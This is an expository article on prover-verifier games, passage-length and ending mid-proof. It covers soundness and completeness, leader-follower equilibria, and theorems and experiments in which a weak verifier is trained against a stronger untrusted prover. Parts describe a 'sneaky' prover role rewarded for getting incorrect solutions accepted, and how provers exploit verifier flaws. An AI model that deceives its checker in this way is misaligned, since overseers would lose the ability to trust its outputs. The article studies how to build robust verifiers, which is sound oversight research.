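# Soundness and completeness at the verifier-led equilibrium of prover-verifier games

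## Proof systems and games in which one player commits first

A prover-verifier game has two players of unequal strength. The stronger player, the prover, is untrusted and sends an answer or a message in support of a claim. The weaker player, the verifier, is trustworthy but could not do the work alone. It accepts, rejects or scores what the prover sends. In machine learning both players are usually neural networks, and researchers study the game as a way to get reliable answers from a model that is more capable than its checker. In the central theorems, the verifier first fixes its rule for accepting, and the prover then does as well as it can against that rule. Under certain assumptions, the verifier ends up accepting correct answers and no incorrect ones.

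Work on prover-verifier games uses terms from two older subjects. Interactive proofs come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Games with a leader and a follower come from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg described them in 1934.

### Checking a claimed factor

Suppose the claim is that 8,051 has a divisor between 2 and 90. A verifier working alone, trying the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order, would find a divisor on the twenty-third attempt. If a prover does the search and sends the message "83", the verifier needs only one division, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still check a proposed divisor in an instant, but nobody has published a method for finding one in reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

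The verifier accepts exactly when the message is a whole number from 2 to 90 that divides the input. If both players receive 8,053, which is prime, the claim is false and the verifier will reject any message the prover sends.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff wrote in 1985 that a proof procedure should make it possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one, and that the verifier's computation should be easy, however long the prover's takes (quoted in Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007). The first two requirements are now called completeness and soundness, respectively.

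### Completeness and soundness

Let X be the set of possible inputs and S the set of inputs for which the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definitions with room for error:

- Completeness with error ε_c: there is a prover with which the verifier accepts every x in S with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness with error ε_s: whatever prover the verifier meets, it rejects every x outside S with probability at least 1 − ε_s.

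The definitions also require that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1. Without this condition, a verifier could satisfy them while ignoring the prover. For example, a verifier that accepts every input with probability q has a completeness error of 1 − q and a soundness error of q, which add up to 1.

In the factor example both errors are zero, because the rule involves no randomness. Errors arise when the verifier makes random choices. Arora and Barak illustrate this with a woman who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, a tester pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, deciding at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and names them, and they repeat the test fifty times. If she has the skill, she passes every round, whereas a bluffer passes one round with probability 1/2 and all fifty with probability 1/2⁵⁰, which is less than one in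 a quadrillion. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, states more generally that a false claim that survives one run with probability at most 1/2 survives k runs with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Textbooks often write the definition with fixed thresholds. Arora and Barak, for example, have the verifier accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The exact numbers matter little, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict pushes both errors towards zero.

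Repetition works only because the verifier makes fresh random choices each time. A verifier without randomness always gives the same verdict on the same message, so repeating the check cannot catch a false claim it has already accepted. A trained network that assigns a fixed score to a fixed text is a verifier of this kind.

Completeness requires only that some prover succeed with true claims, while soundness must hold against every prover. Requiring every prover to succeed with true claims would be pointless, since a prover can always send a useless message. For example, the verifier correctly rejects a prover that sends "10" for 8,051. Soundness against a single well-behaved prover would not be enough either. If that prover stayed silent whenever the claim was false, a verifier that accepted any number at all would never make a mistake, but only because the prover was honest. As Goldreich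 points out, a verifier that trusts the prover needs no proof.

A verifier can trivially achieve perfect soundness by rejecting everything, or perfect completeness by accepting everything.

In the classical theory, "every prover" means every possible strategy, including those that no computer could carry out. Hammond and Adam-Day specify a set of permitted strategies for the prover and another for the verifier, and which problems have a valid proof system depends on both sets. A smaller set of provers makes soundness easier to achieve but weakens the guarantee, which doesn't cover provers outside the set. It can also make completeness harder to achieve if it excludes the only good prover.

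### Best responses and the value of going first

Game theory describes each player by a set of strategies and a loss, a number that the player tries to make small. Payoff, utility and reward are the same thing with the sign reversed, so larger is better. A verifier's strategy fixes a verdict for every input and message, and a prover's strategy fixes a message for every input. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, the verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the verifier gives the right answer a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

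A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the smallest loss, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

The order of moves can change the outcome, as in the following example. An inspector decides whether to check a piece of work, and a contractor decides whether to do the work honestly or bluff. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff, then the contractor's.

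| | Contractor bluffs | Contractor works honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector skips the check | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Inspector checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The numbers come from a standard example that Conitzer (2016) discusses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. He labels the moves only with letters, and the inspector and the contractor are one possible interpretation.

If both choose at the same time, the inspector skips, because checking lowers the inspector's payoff by one point whatever the contractor does (0 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 3). The contractor can work this out and therefore bluffs. These choices give each player 1 point and are the game's only Nash equilibrium.

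If the inspector commits to checking before the contractor chooses, the contractor would get 0 from bluffing and 1 from honest work. The contractor therefore works honestly, and the inspector gets 2. Committing doubles her payoff, even though checking looks like the worse move when the payoffs are compared cell by cell.

This is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses first, anticipating that the follower will play a best response. If L₁ is the leader's loss and w₂*(w₁) is the follower's best response to the leader's strategy w₁, the leader picks the w₁ that minimises L₁(w₁, w₂*(w₁)). In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player minimises its loss with the other's strategy held fixed. In the table, when the inspector checks and the contractor works honestly, she could raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by skipping if the contractor's choice stayed fixed, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium.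 As leader, she doesn't commit to skipping because the contractor would then bluff, leaving her with 1.

The result depends on the commitment being binding and the follower seeing it. As Conitzer points out, an inspector who merely announces that she will check gains nothing, because she would still save a point by skipping the check. The contractor knows this and bluffs as before. Between neural networks, the natural counterpart of a binding commitment is to freeze the verifier's weights before training the prover against it.

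The inspector can do better still by committing to a probability. If she checks with probability q, honest work brings the contractor q on average and bluffing brings him 1 − q, so anything above one half keeps him honest. Her own average is then 3 − q. At q = 0.51 she gets 2.49, and she can come as close to 2.5 as she likes. (The contractor must see the probability but not the outcome of the draw. If he saw the outcome, he would bluff whenever it came up "skip".)

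At exactly one half the contractor is indifferent, so the inspector's payoff depends on how he breaks the tie. She gets 2.5 if he works honestly and 0.5 if he bluffs. Conitzer's solution breaks the tie in the leader's favour, which makes committing to one half optimal. Hammond and Adam-Day instead define the equilibrium so that the leader prepares for whichever of the follower's equilibrium responses is worst for her. Under that rule this game has no best commitment, because any commitment can be improved on. Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique, but a theorem about "the" equilibrium can hold under one tie-breaking convention and fail under another.

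Conitzer notes that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the best mixed strategies to commit to are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, so a leader who may randomise neither gains nor loses by going first. Prover-verifier games are not zero-sum, because both players do better if the verifier accepts a true claim. Their interests conflict only when the claim is false.

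### A question about the input, or a verdict on a solution

The literature uses "prover-verifier game" for two tasks that are easy to run together.

In the task that Anil and colleagues study, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question about an input with the help of a message from the prover. One of their examples asks whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If there is no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and a good verifier answers no. The factor example has the same form, and in both examples the input determines the correct answer before the prover sends anything.

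In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the verifier a different task. The prover writes a solution to a school mathematics problem, and the verifier scores from 0 to 1 how likely the final answer is to be right. Suppose pens come in packs of three for £2, and the problem is to find the cost of twelve pens. One prover writes that twelve pens make four packs and four times two is 8. Another writes that twelve times two is 24. The verifier should accept the first solution and reject the second, so the right verdict depends on what the prover writes, even though the problem is the same. An honest prover can always gain acceptance on a solvable problem if it is able to find a correct solution, whereas no honest message can earn a "yes" for a picture that contains no plus.

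Correctness in this task also depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. A prover that writes "twelve minus four is 8" has reached the right price by nonsense, but its solution still counts as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues also change the definition of completeness. For Anil and colleagues, the verifier is complete if some prover can get it to say "yes" whenever "yes" is true. Kirchner and colleagues also require the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept each solution. If the best available prover gets one problem in twenty wrong, completeness fails on their definition, even when the verifier judges every solution correctly. Their soundness condition is closer to the classical one, requiring the verifier to reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could write.

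Judging a solution becomes a yes-or-no question when the solution is part of the input. Hammond and Adam-Day do this with programming tasks, where an input is a specification together with a piece of code and the question is whether the code meets the specification. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, does the same for model outputs in general, where the claim to prove is that the model's output on x equals the right output on x. The definitions carry over, but the game may not, because the prover now writes part of the input that the verifier judges, whereas neither player controls the picture in the picture task. A theorem about one task therefore needs a new proof before anyone relies on it for the other.

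### Why learn a verifier at all

A programmer can write a checker for divisors in one line, so the verifier does not need to be learned. Fixed, hand-written verifiers like this one give strong guarantees. But most tasks that people would like to give a language model cannot be checked this way. Hammond and Adam-Day's running example is a programming request made in ordinary language that also relies on much unstated knowledge about the world. They assume that nobody can practically translate it into the formal specification that verification software needs. Paradise notes a more extreme case, where nobody can write down the correct function and only examples of its inputs and outputs are available.

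School mathematics lies in between. During training, Kirchner and colleagues use a small program to compare each final answer with an answer key. But the program can't check answers to a new problem that has no key, and the verifier has only the problem and the solution to judge from.

The remaining option is to train a verifier on examples with known verdicts, as in ordinary machine learning. On its own, this gives the wrong kind of assurance. Paradise distinguishes trust in a model's average accuracy from trust in one particular output, and the same distinction applies to verifiers. A verifier that judges 99% of sampled solutions correctly may still be unsound, because soundness concerns every message a prover could send, and a prover that gains from acceptance will look for the ones the verifier wrongly accepts. Anil and colleagues proposed the prover-verifier game to make that search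 part of training. The prover searches for messages that convince the verifier, whether or not they are true, while the verifier learns which ones to accept.

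## Why the verifier must commit before the prover

In the game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, whether the verifier learns to check depends on the players' goals and on the order of events, meaning which player chooses a strategy first and whether either already knows the input when choosing. According to their main theorem, only two of the eight possible orders make every equilibrium complete and sound. In both, the verifier commits before the prover moves and before the input is revealed.

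### The two losses and the main assumption

Each input x has a correct label y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover reads x and sends a single message z. The verifier reads both and gives a probability to each label, and the exchange ends there. The two losses, averaged over the inputs, are:

- Verifier: −log P(y | x, z), where P(y | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives to the correct label.
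- Prover: −log P(1 | x, z), where P(1 | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes".

The prover's loss does not include the correct label, so the prover argues for "yes" whether or not "yes" is right. Inputs whose correct label is "yes" therefore test completeness, and those whose correct label is "no" test soundness.

Other convex penalties would serve as well as the logarithm, but Anil and colleagues prefer the logarithm for its gradient during training. If a network turns its scores into probabilities in the usual way, the gradient shrinks to zero only when the verifier gives full probability to the player's target label. A prover therefore still gets a strong signal about how to change its message when the verifier confidently rejects it.

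The theorems use simplified strategies. A prover policy p assigns one message to each input. The verifier can distribute weight over several base verifiers, each of which answers 0 or 1 to each pair of input and message. If base verifiers with a total weight of 0.7 answer 1, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Both players can use constant strategies, such as always sending the same message or always answering "no".

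The main assumption is that the stock contains a base verifier v* with two properties, where f(x) is the correct label of x:

- Completeness: there is a prover policy p with v*(x, p(x)) = f(x) for every x.
- Soundness: for every prover policy p and every x, v*(x, p(x)) = 1 only if f(x) = 1.

The divisor check is a verifier of this kind. The theorems assume that such a verifier exists for a given problem. They concern whether players who follow their own interests will end up using it.

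### Eight orders of events

In the table, "instance" means the input and its label, and braces mean that the players choose simultaneously. The two middle columns give the results that Anil and colleagues report.

| Order of events | Is every complete and sound pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
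| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| {Prover, verifier}, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, {prover, verifier} | No | No | Trivial verifier |

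The easiest failure to understand is the trivial verifier, which is possible in the last four rows because the verifier can choose its strategy based on the instance. If the instance is 8,051 with the label "yes", the verifier can commit to answering "yes" to everything. Its loss is zero, but it has not learned to check anything and would also accept a false claim about 8,053.

The table also has a "No" in the second column for these four orders, which the paper's argument doesn't support. A sound check has zero loss on a known instance, as the constant answer does, so both are equilibria if the definition allows ties. The problem with these orders is that nothing in the game favours the check over the constant answer.

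### A prover that leads says nothing

Anil and colleagues show the flood-the-zone failure on a very small problem, a simplified binary erasure channel. The name comes from information theory, where an erasure channel either delivers a bit intact or loses it. Here the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct label is the input itself. The verifier sees only the message. The prover has two policies:

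- Informative: send 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when it is 1.
- Silent: send 2 whatever the input is.

The prover cannot send the message 1 when the input is 0, so that message proves the input is not 0. The verifier can spread its weight over three base verifiers. One, the check, answers "yes" to the message 1 and "no" to 0 and 2. Another always answers "no", and the third always answers "yes".

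Suppose the prover leads and commits to the informative policy. The verifier's best response is to put all its weight on the check, which gives it a loss of zero. The prover has no loss when the input is 1, but when the input is 0 the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero. The prover's loss is then −log 0, which is infinite, so its average loss is infinite too.

If the prover commits to silence instead, the verifier learns nothing from the message. Its best response is to split its weight equally between "always no" and "always yes", which gives each label a probability of one half. Both players then have a loss of 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms. The prover chooses silence because it prefers this loss to an infinite one.

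The example doesn't need an infinite loss, because the prover would also do worse by revealing only a little. Suppose it sends the proof for half of the inputs that are 1 and stays silent otherwise. A quarter of all messages are then proofs, on which the prover's loss is zero. The other three quarters are silence, and only a third of those come from a 1. The verifier therefore responds to silence by giving "yes" a probability of 1/3, so the prover's loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average loss is 1.19 bits, still worse than with complete silence.

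The same thing happens in general. The verifier's best response to a message is to give "yes" the probability that the label is "yes" given that message. The average of these probabilities over all messages equals the share of "yes" inputs, so the prover can spread them out but can't raise their average. Because −log is convex, spreading them out increases the prover's average loss. A prover that leads therefore does best if its messages carry no information about the label. Anil and colleagues named this failure after the propaganda tactic of releasing so much material that people can no longer tell what is true.

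Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes the same constraint in economics. A prosecutor can raise the chance of conviction, even before a fully rational judge, by choosing how to select and arrange the evidence. The prosecutor gains from partial disclosure because the judge must either convict or acquit. Suppose that one fifth of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge convicts nobody. If the prosecutor can produce the same incriminating signal for all the guilty and an equal number of the innocent, the judge will convict two fifths of the defendants. The prover in the prover-verifier game has no such threshold, since its loss falls smoothly as the probability of "yes" rises. A threshold would not fix the prover-led game anyway, because half of the convictions in the courtroom example are wrong.

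Committing first to an honest strategy can still be the right choice for a prover in games with other payoffs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, relies on prover-led equilibria because in its game a prover that always answers correctly wins against any opponent.

### The same channel when the verifier leads

Now the verifier commits first, putting 99% of its weight on the check and 1% on "always yes". It then always answers "yes" to the message 1, and answers "yes" to any other message with probability 0.01. The table compares the losses, in bits, with those from the prover-led game.

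| Leader | Verifier's strategy | Prover's policy | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Check | Informative | Infinite | 0 |
| Prover | Half "always no", half "always yes" | Silent | 1 | 1 |
| Verifier | 99% check, 1% "always yes" | Informative | 3.32 | 0.007 |
| Verifier | 99% check, 1% "always yes" | Silent | 6.64 | 3.33 |

When the prover has a proof, staying silent now gives it twice the loss of sending the proof, so it chooses the informative policy and the verifier is almost always right. The prover's loss is 3.32 bits, compared with 1 bit if it were the leader. But it can no longer make the verifier treat silence as neutral, because the verifier has already fixed its response to silence.

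The verifier keeps 1% of its weight off the check to give the prover a reason to prefer the informative policy. If the verifier put all its weight on the check, it would reject every input that is 0, and the prover's average loss would be infinite under both policies. The prover might then stay silent, in which case the verifier would answer "no" to every 1 and have an infinite loss itself. Hammond and Adam-Day's rule, under which a leader prepares for the least favourable best response, would therefore rule out a full commitment to the check. No partial commitment would be best either, because the verifier can always gain a little by cutting the 1% further.

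The check becomes an equilibrium if a convention breaks ties in the leader's favour, or if the order of play changes to verifier, instance, prover. In that order, the prover already knows the input when it chooses what to send. If the input is 1, the prover's loss is zero if it sends the proof and infinite if it stays silent, so it sends the proof. If the input is 0, the verifier rejects whatever it receives, so it doesn't matter what the prover sends.

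### Simultaneous play and the coordination problem

When both players choose their strategies at the same time, before the instance appears, the good outcome is still an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. Suppose the prover is silent and the verifier ignores the messages, giving each label a probability of one half. The verifier can't gain by using the messages, because they contain no information, and the prover can't gain by sending proofs, because the verifier would ignore them. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a loss of 1 bit for each player.

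Anil and colleagues describe a coordination problem in which neither player can start using a proof protocol alone. A verifier that leads avoids this problem because it can compare the outcome of ignoring messages with the outcome of committing to check them, and that commitment gives the prover a reason to supply proofs.

They also prove that every verifier-led equilibrium in their game is a Nash equilibrium. This was not true of the inspector and the contractor, because the inspector lost a point by checking. The prover-verifier game has no penalty for checking. A verifier that uses a complete and sound rule and receives good proofs has zero loss, so it cannot do better by changing its rule while the prover's policy stays fixed. The result would not hold if the verifier's loss included the time or computing power used for each check.

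### The proof of the main theorem

Theorem 2 in the paper covers the two orders of play in which the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before the instance is given. By this theorem, a pair of strategies is a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when it is a complete and sound protocol.

The easier direction assumes a complete and sound verifier v* and a prover policy p that supplies its proofs. On "yes" inputs, p already has zero loss. On "no" inputs, v* rejects every message, so the prover can't reduce its loss by sending something else, and p is therefore a best response. The verifier answers every input correctly, so its loss is zero, the minimum, and no other commitment can do better.

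For the other direction, Anil and colleagues suppose that the verifier is not complete and sound and show that it can't be in equilibrium. If the verifier is flawed, it must have put some weight on a flawed base verifier. There are two cases:

1. The base verifier is incomplete. Then there is a "yes" input for which no prover can get it to answer "yes". On that input the verifier gives some probability to the wrong label, so its loss is above zero.
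2. The base verifier is unsound. Then there is a "no" input for which some prover policy gets it to answer "yes". Again, they conclude, the verifier's loss is above zero.

A flawed verifier is not in equilibrium, because it could do better by switching to v*, which would give it a loss of exactly zero.

The argument for incompleteness works against any prover, provided that the input in question occurs. The argument for unsoundness also requires that the prover's best response include the deceptive message, because the existence of a policy that would fool the verifier does not imply that the verifier is fooled. The theorem therefore assumes that a self-interested prover will find and use every flaw in the verifier.

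That can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the divisor check has one fault, which is that it accepts "7" as a divisor of the prime 8,053. The possible inputs are 8,051, 8,053 and 8,059, and the prover chooses its policy before learning which one will come up. Since 8,059 is also prime, the verifier correctly rejects every message about it. This makes the prover's average loss infinite whatever it sends for the other two numbers, so exploiting the fault doesn't reduce that loss. If ties are broken in the leader's favour, the prover doesn't exploit the fault, and the faulty verifier has zero loss and counts as an equilibrium.

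Revealing the instance before the prover chooses removes the problem. A prover that knows the number is 8,053 will send "7", because that avoids an infinite loss. Smoothing the verifier's answers, so that it never gives any label a probability of exactly zero, also helps, because every loss is then finite and each extra acceptance lowers the prover's expected loss. If the verifier moves first, the prover second, and the instance is revealed last, the proof as printed needs a repair of this kind. It also needs a prover class rich enough that exploiting a fault on one input doesn't force the prover to give up acceptances on others.

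The theorem is also limited to protocols without error. Hammond and Adam-Day note that requiring zero soundness error confines the theorem to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs a computer can check quickly. They also construct a counterexample in which the verifier has to randomise and the equivalence no longer holds.

### What gradient descent does on the channel

An equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it, so Anil and colleagues analyse gradient descent on a fuller version of the erasure channel. In this version, the prover can randomise and may have several "erasure" messages, which it can send whatever the input is. As before, it can't send 1 when the input is 0 or 0 when the input is 1. Since the erasure messages all work alike, the proof treats them as one.

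Two numbers then describe the prover. Let a be the share of 1-inputs for which it sends the proof, and b the share of 0-inputs for which it admits the truth by sending 0. The verifier learns much faster than the prover, so at each moment it has already adjusted to the current a and b. It also trains with label smoothing, which pulls its answers slightly away from certainty. With a smoothing strength of λ, it gives "yes" these probabilities:

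- After the message 1: q₁ = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ)
- After the message 0: q₀ = λ / (1 + 2λ)
- After an erasure: q₂ = (1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)) / ((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ))

Up to a constant factor, the prover's loss is −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂.

In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier's current probabilities as fixed. The slope of its loss in a is log q₂ − log q₁, which is negative as long as the verifier gives "yes" a higher probability after a proof than after an erasure, so gradient descent increases a. The slope in b is log q₂ − log q₀, which is positive, so b decreases. For example, if a and b are both one half and λ is 0.1, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 after an erasure, 0.92 after a proof and 0.08 after an admission. The slopes, with natural logarithms, are then −0.61 for a and 1.79 for b. As Theorem 4 states, the prover sends more proofs and makes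 fewer admissions until it proves every 1-input, at which point an erasure can come only from a 0 and the verifier treats it as a "no".

A prover that leads also accounts for the verifier's reaction. If it sends more proofs, silence becomes more suspicious, which works against the prover whenever it has no proof to send. This adds a term to each slope. In the same example, the slope in a changes from −0.61 to 0.23, and the slope in b falls from 1.79 to 0.96. Both slopes are now positive, so gradient descent lowers both a and b until the prover sends only erasures. By Theorem 5, this happens from any starting point at which the prover sends every permitted message at least occasionally.

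The verifier adjusts almost immediately in both analyses, but the prover in the simultaneous game, unlike the prover in the other analysis, doesn't anticipate the adjustment. This leads to the good outcome. Theorem 4 has the same condition on the starting point, which excludes a prover that begins in complete silence, so the analysis starts away from the coordination problem. For the verifier-led orders, Anil and colleagues claim only that gradient descent converges when it starts close to the equilibrium, and they include no proof.

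### Two experiments and a test with a frozen verifier

Computing a verifier-led equilibrium directly requires working out how the prover's best response changes with each adjustment to the verifier, which often takes too much computation. Anil and colleagues instead trained the two networks in alternation, aiming for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-led equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium first and then test whether it was the kind they wanted.

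High accuracy during training is not a sufficient test, because the verifier may have learned to recognise a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the correct label. A prover with more training could drop it. The verifier's weights were therefore frozen, and the verifier was attacked in two ways. In the first attack, the prover trained for a further 500 steps against the frozen verifier, which corresponds to the order verifier, prover, instance. In the second, a powerful optimiser adjusted the message for each input to bring the verifier as close to "yes" as it could, which corresponds to the order verifier, instance, prover.

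The first task, the erasure channel, used small networks and 16 possible messages. The verifier received five updates for each update of the prover, which helped keep the verifier from ignoring the messages early on. It soon learned that the message 0 meant "no", and after about 400 iterations it had learned the full protocol.

The second task, FindThePlus, uses ten-by-ten pictures of red and blue pixels. Each contains one plus sign, three pixels across, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can inspect only parts of the picture and depends on the prover's message to decide where to look. The message is a list of 32 numbers with no built-in meaning, so the players had to learn how to communicate a position. Before the game began, Anil and colleagues briefly trained the prover to recognise the plus's colour, until it was right about 80% of the time. This made its first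 messages informative enough for the verifier to start using them.

For comparison, other prover-verifier pairs trained collaboratively, with the prover rewarded when the verifier gave the correct answer. The pairs were evaluated with their verifiers frozen.

| Task | Training | Recall under both attacks | Precision, retrained prover | Precision, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Prover-verifier game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
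| Erasure channel | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Prover-verifier game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of "yes" inputs that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs for which "yes" is correct. The figures for the collaboratively trained verifiers are impossible under these definitions, because when half the inputs are "yes", a verifier that accepts all of them has a precision of at least 0.5, even if it accepts everything else. The paper's captions describe the same figures as specificity, the share of "no" inputs that the verifier rejects, which would make them possible. On that reading, the collaboratively trained verifiers accepted every false claim once the prover tried to mislead them, while the game-trained verifiers rejected all or nearly all such claims.

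The channel example shows why collaboration fails. Two cooperating players can agree, for example, that the message 7 means "yes". This works perfectly while the prover is honest, but nothing prevents it from sending 7 when the input is 0. In the game, the verifier soon learns not to rely on a message that the prover can send for any input, and to rely instead on the one that the prover can't fake. On FindThePlus, the trained players learned to exchange coordinates, as described earlier.

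The near-perfect scores are best cases. On the channel, training continued until the frozen verifier scored 1.0, so the reported score was also the stopping rule. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues report the best of four runs with different random seeds, at the checkpoint where the frozen verifier was most accurate against optimised messages. They give no figures for the other three runs. The experiment shows that this training can produce a robust verifier on a small visual task, but not how often it does so or whether the verifier stays robust as training continues.

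The attacks can find only false proofs that an optimiser can reach, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others that are hard to find. This hardly matters on the channel, because the verifier has only 16 messages to judge and one can check them all by hand. A message of 32 freely chosen numbers leaves far more room for a false proof that both attacks missed.

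## The equilibrium theorem for written solutions

The theorem of Anil and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to written solutions, because the prover controls whether its solution is correct. A prover rewarded only for acceptance could send correct solutions every time, which would leave untested whether the verifier also accepts incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues therefore give the prover two roles, one of which rewards incorrect solutions, and prove a separate theorem for this game.

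### The verifier's loss and the prover's reward

Let x be a problem and z a written solution that includes a final answer. The solution's correctness c(x, z) is 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads x and z and gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The prover is a single model that receives a role along with the problem. It sends the solution h(x) in the helpful role and s(x) in the sneaky role, and the verifier doesn't see the role.

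The verifier's loss gives equal weight to helpful and sneaky solutions, with E standing for the average over problems:

L_V = ½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

The function l compares a score v with the true correctness c. It must be zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Squared error, (v − c)², and the logarithmic loss from the yes-or-no game both have this property. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues don't need l to be convex.

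The prover's reward also gives the two roles equal weight:

R_P = ½ E[ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x))) ]

The reward r(v, q) depends on the score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution is role-aligned and 0 if it is not. The theorem places two conditions on it:

- Alignment condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one.
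- Score condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among role-aligned solutions, a higher score earns more.

The alignment condition requires that a sneaky prover receive a higher reward for an incorrect solution with a score of 0 than for a correct solution with a score of 1. A helpful prover must receive a higher reward for a correct solution that the verifier rejects than for an incorrect one that it accepts. One simple reward that meets both conditions is 1 + v for a role-aligned solution with score v and 0 for a misaligned one.

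### What "necessary and sufficient" means

The theorem assumes that the prover can use every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. For a verifier v* and a helpful policy h*, the two properties are:

- Completeness: c(x, h*(x)) = 1 and v*(x, h*(x)) = 1 for every x.
- Soundness: for every prover policy s and every x, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v*(x, s(x)) = 0.

When every mapping is available, for each incorrect solution there is a prover policy that sends it. Soundness therefore requires the verifier to give a score of exactly zero to every incorrect solution to every problem.

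Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues states that the existence of a verifier-led equilibrium (v*, h*, s*) is necessary and sufficient for these properties to hold for the verifier and its prover. The word "existence" is a little misleading. A verifier that scores every solution correctly always belongs to an equilibrium, so an equilibrium exists in any case, and its existence can't make some other pair complete and sound. What the proof establishes is a pair of statements about particular strategies:

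1. If v* and h* are complete and sound, there is a sneaky policy s* that makes (v*, h*, s*) a verifier-led equilibrium.
2. If (v*, h*, s*) is any verifier-led equilibrium, then v* and h* are complete and sound.

The proof also assumes that every problem has positive probability and has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

### From a complete and sound pair to an equilibrium

The prover can use any mapping, so its choice on one problem doesn't restrict its choice on another. A best response therefore earns the highest possible reward on each problem in each role.

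Suppose v* and h* are complete and sound, and let s* answer each problem with any incorrect solution. In the helpful role, the prover sends correct solutions that score 1. Its reward is then r(1, 1), the highest value r can take, so the prover can't improve on these solutions.

In the sneaky role, the prover sends incorrect solutions that score 0, which earn r(0, 1). Switching to a different incorrect solution wouldn't help, because by soundness it would also score 0. Switching to a correct solution would earn r(v, 0) for some score v, which is less than r(0, 1) by the alignment condition. The sneaky prover is therefore also playing a best response, although it never fools the verifier.

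The verifier correctly scores every helpful solution 1 and every sneaky one 0. Its loss is therefore ½ l(1, 1) + ½ l(0, 0) = 0. No other commitment can have a lower loss, so the three strategies form an equilibrium.

### From an equilibrium to a complete and sound pair

The other half starts from an arbitrary equilibrium (v*, h*, s*) and first shows that the verifier's loss is zero. Kirchner and colleagues take this as known. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, explain why in proving a similar theorem for a prover that rewrites a fixed solver's answers. A perfect classifier, which scores every solution by its true correctness, has zero loss whatever the prover sends. A verifier that leads could commit to this classifier, so its loss at equilibrium can't be higher. This assumes that the verifier's options include a perfect classifier, which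 is a strong assumption for the weaker player.

Now suppose completeness fails. Then on some problem x the helpful prover sends either an incorrect solution or a correct one that scores less than 1.

If h*(x) is incorrect, the prover could replace it with any correct solution and leave its other answers unchanged. Its reward would rise by the alignment condition, so h* is not a best response, which contradicts the equilibrium assumption.

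If h*(x) is correct but v*(x, h*(x)) < 1, then l(v*(x, h*(x)), 1) is positive. Since x has positive probability, the verifier's average loss is also positive, which contradicts the result that it is zero.

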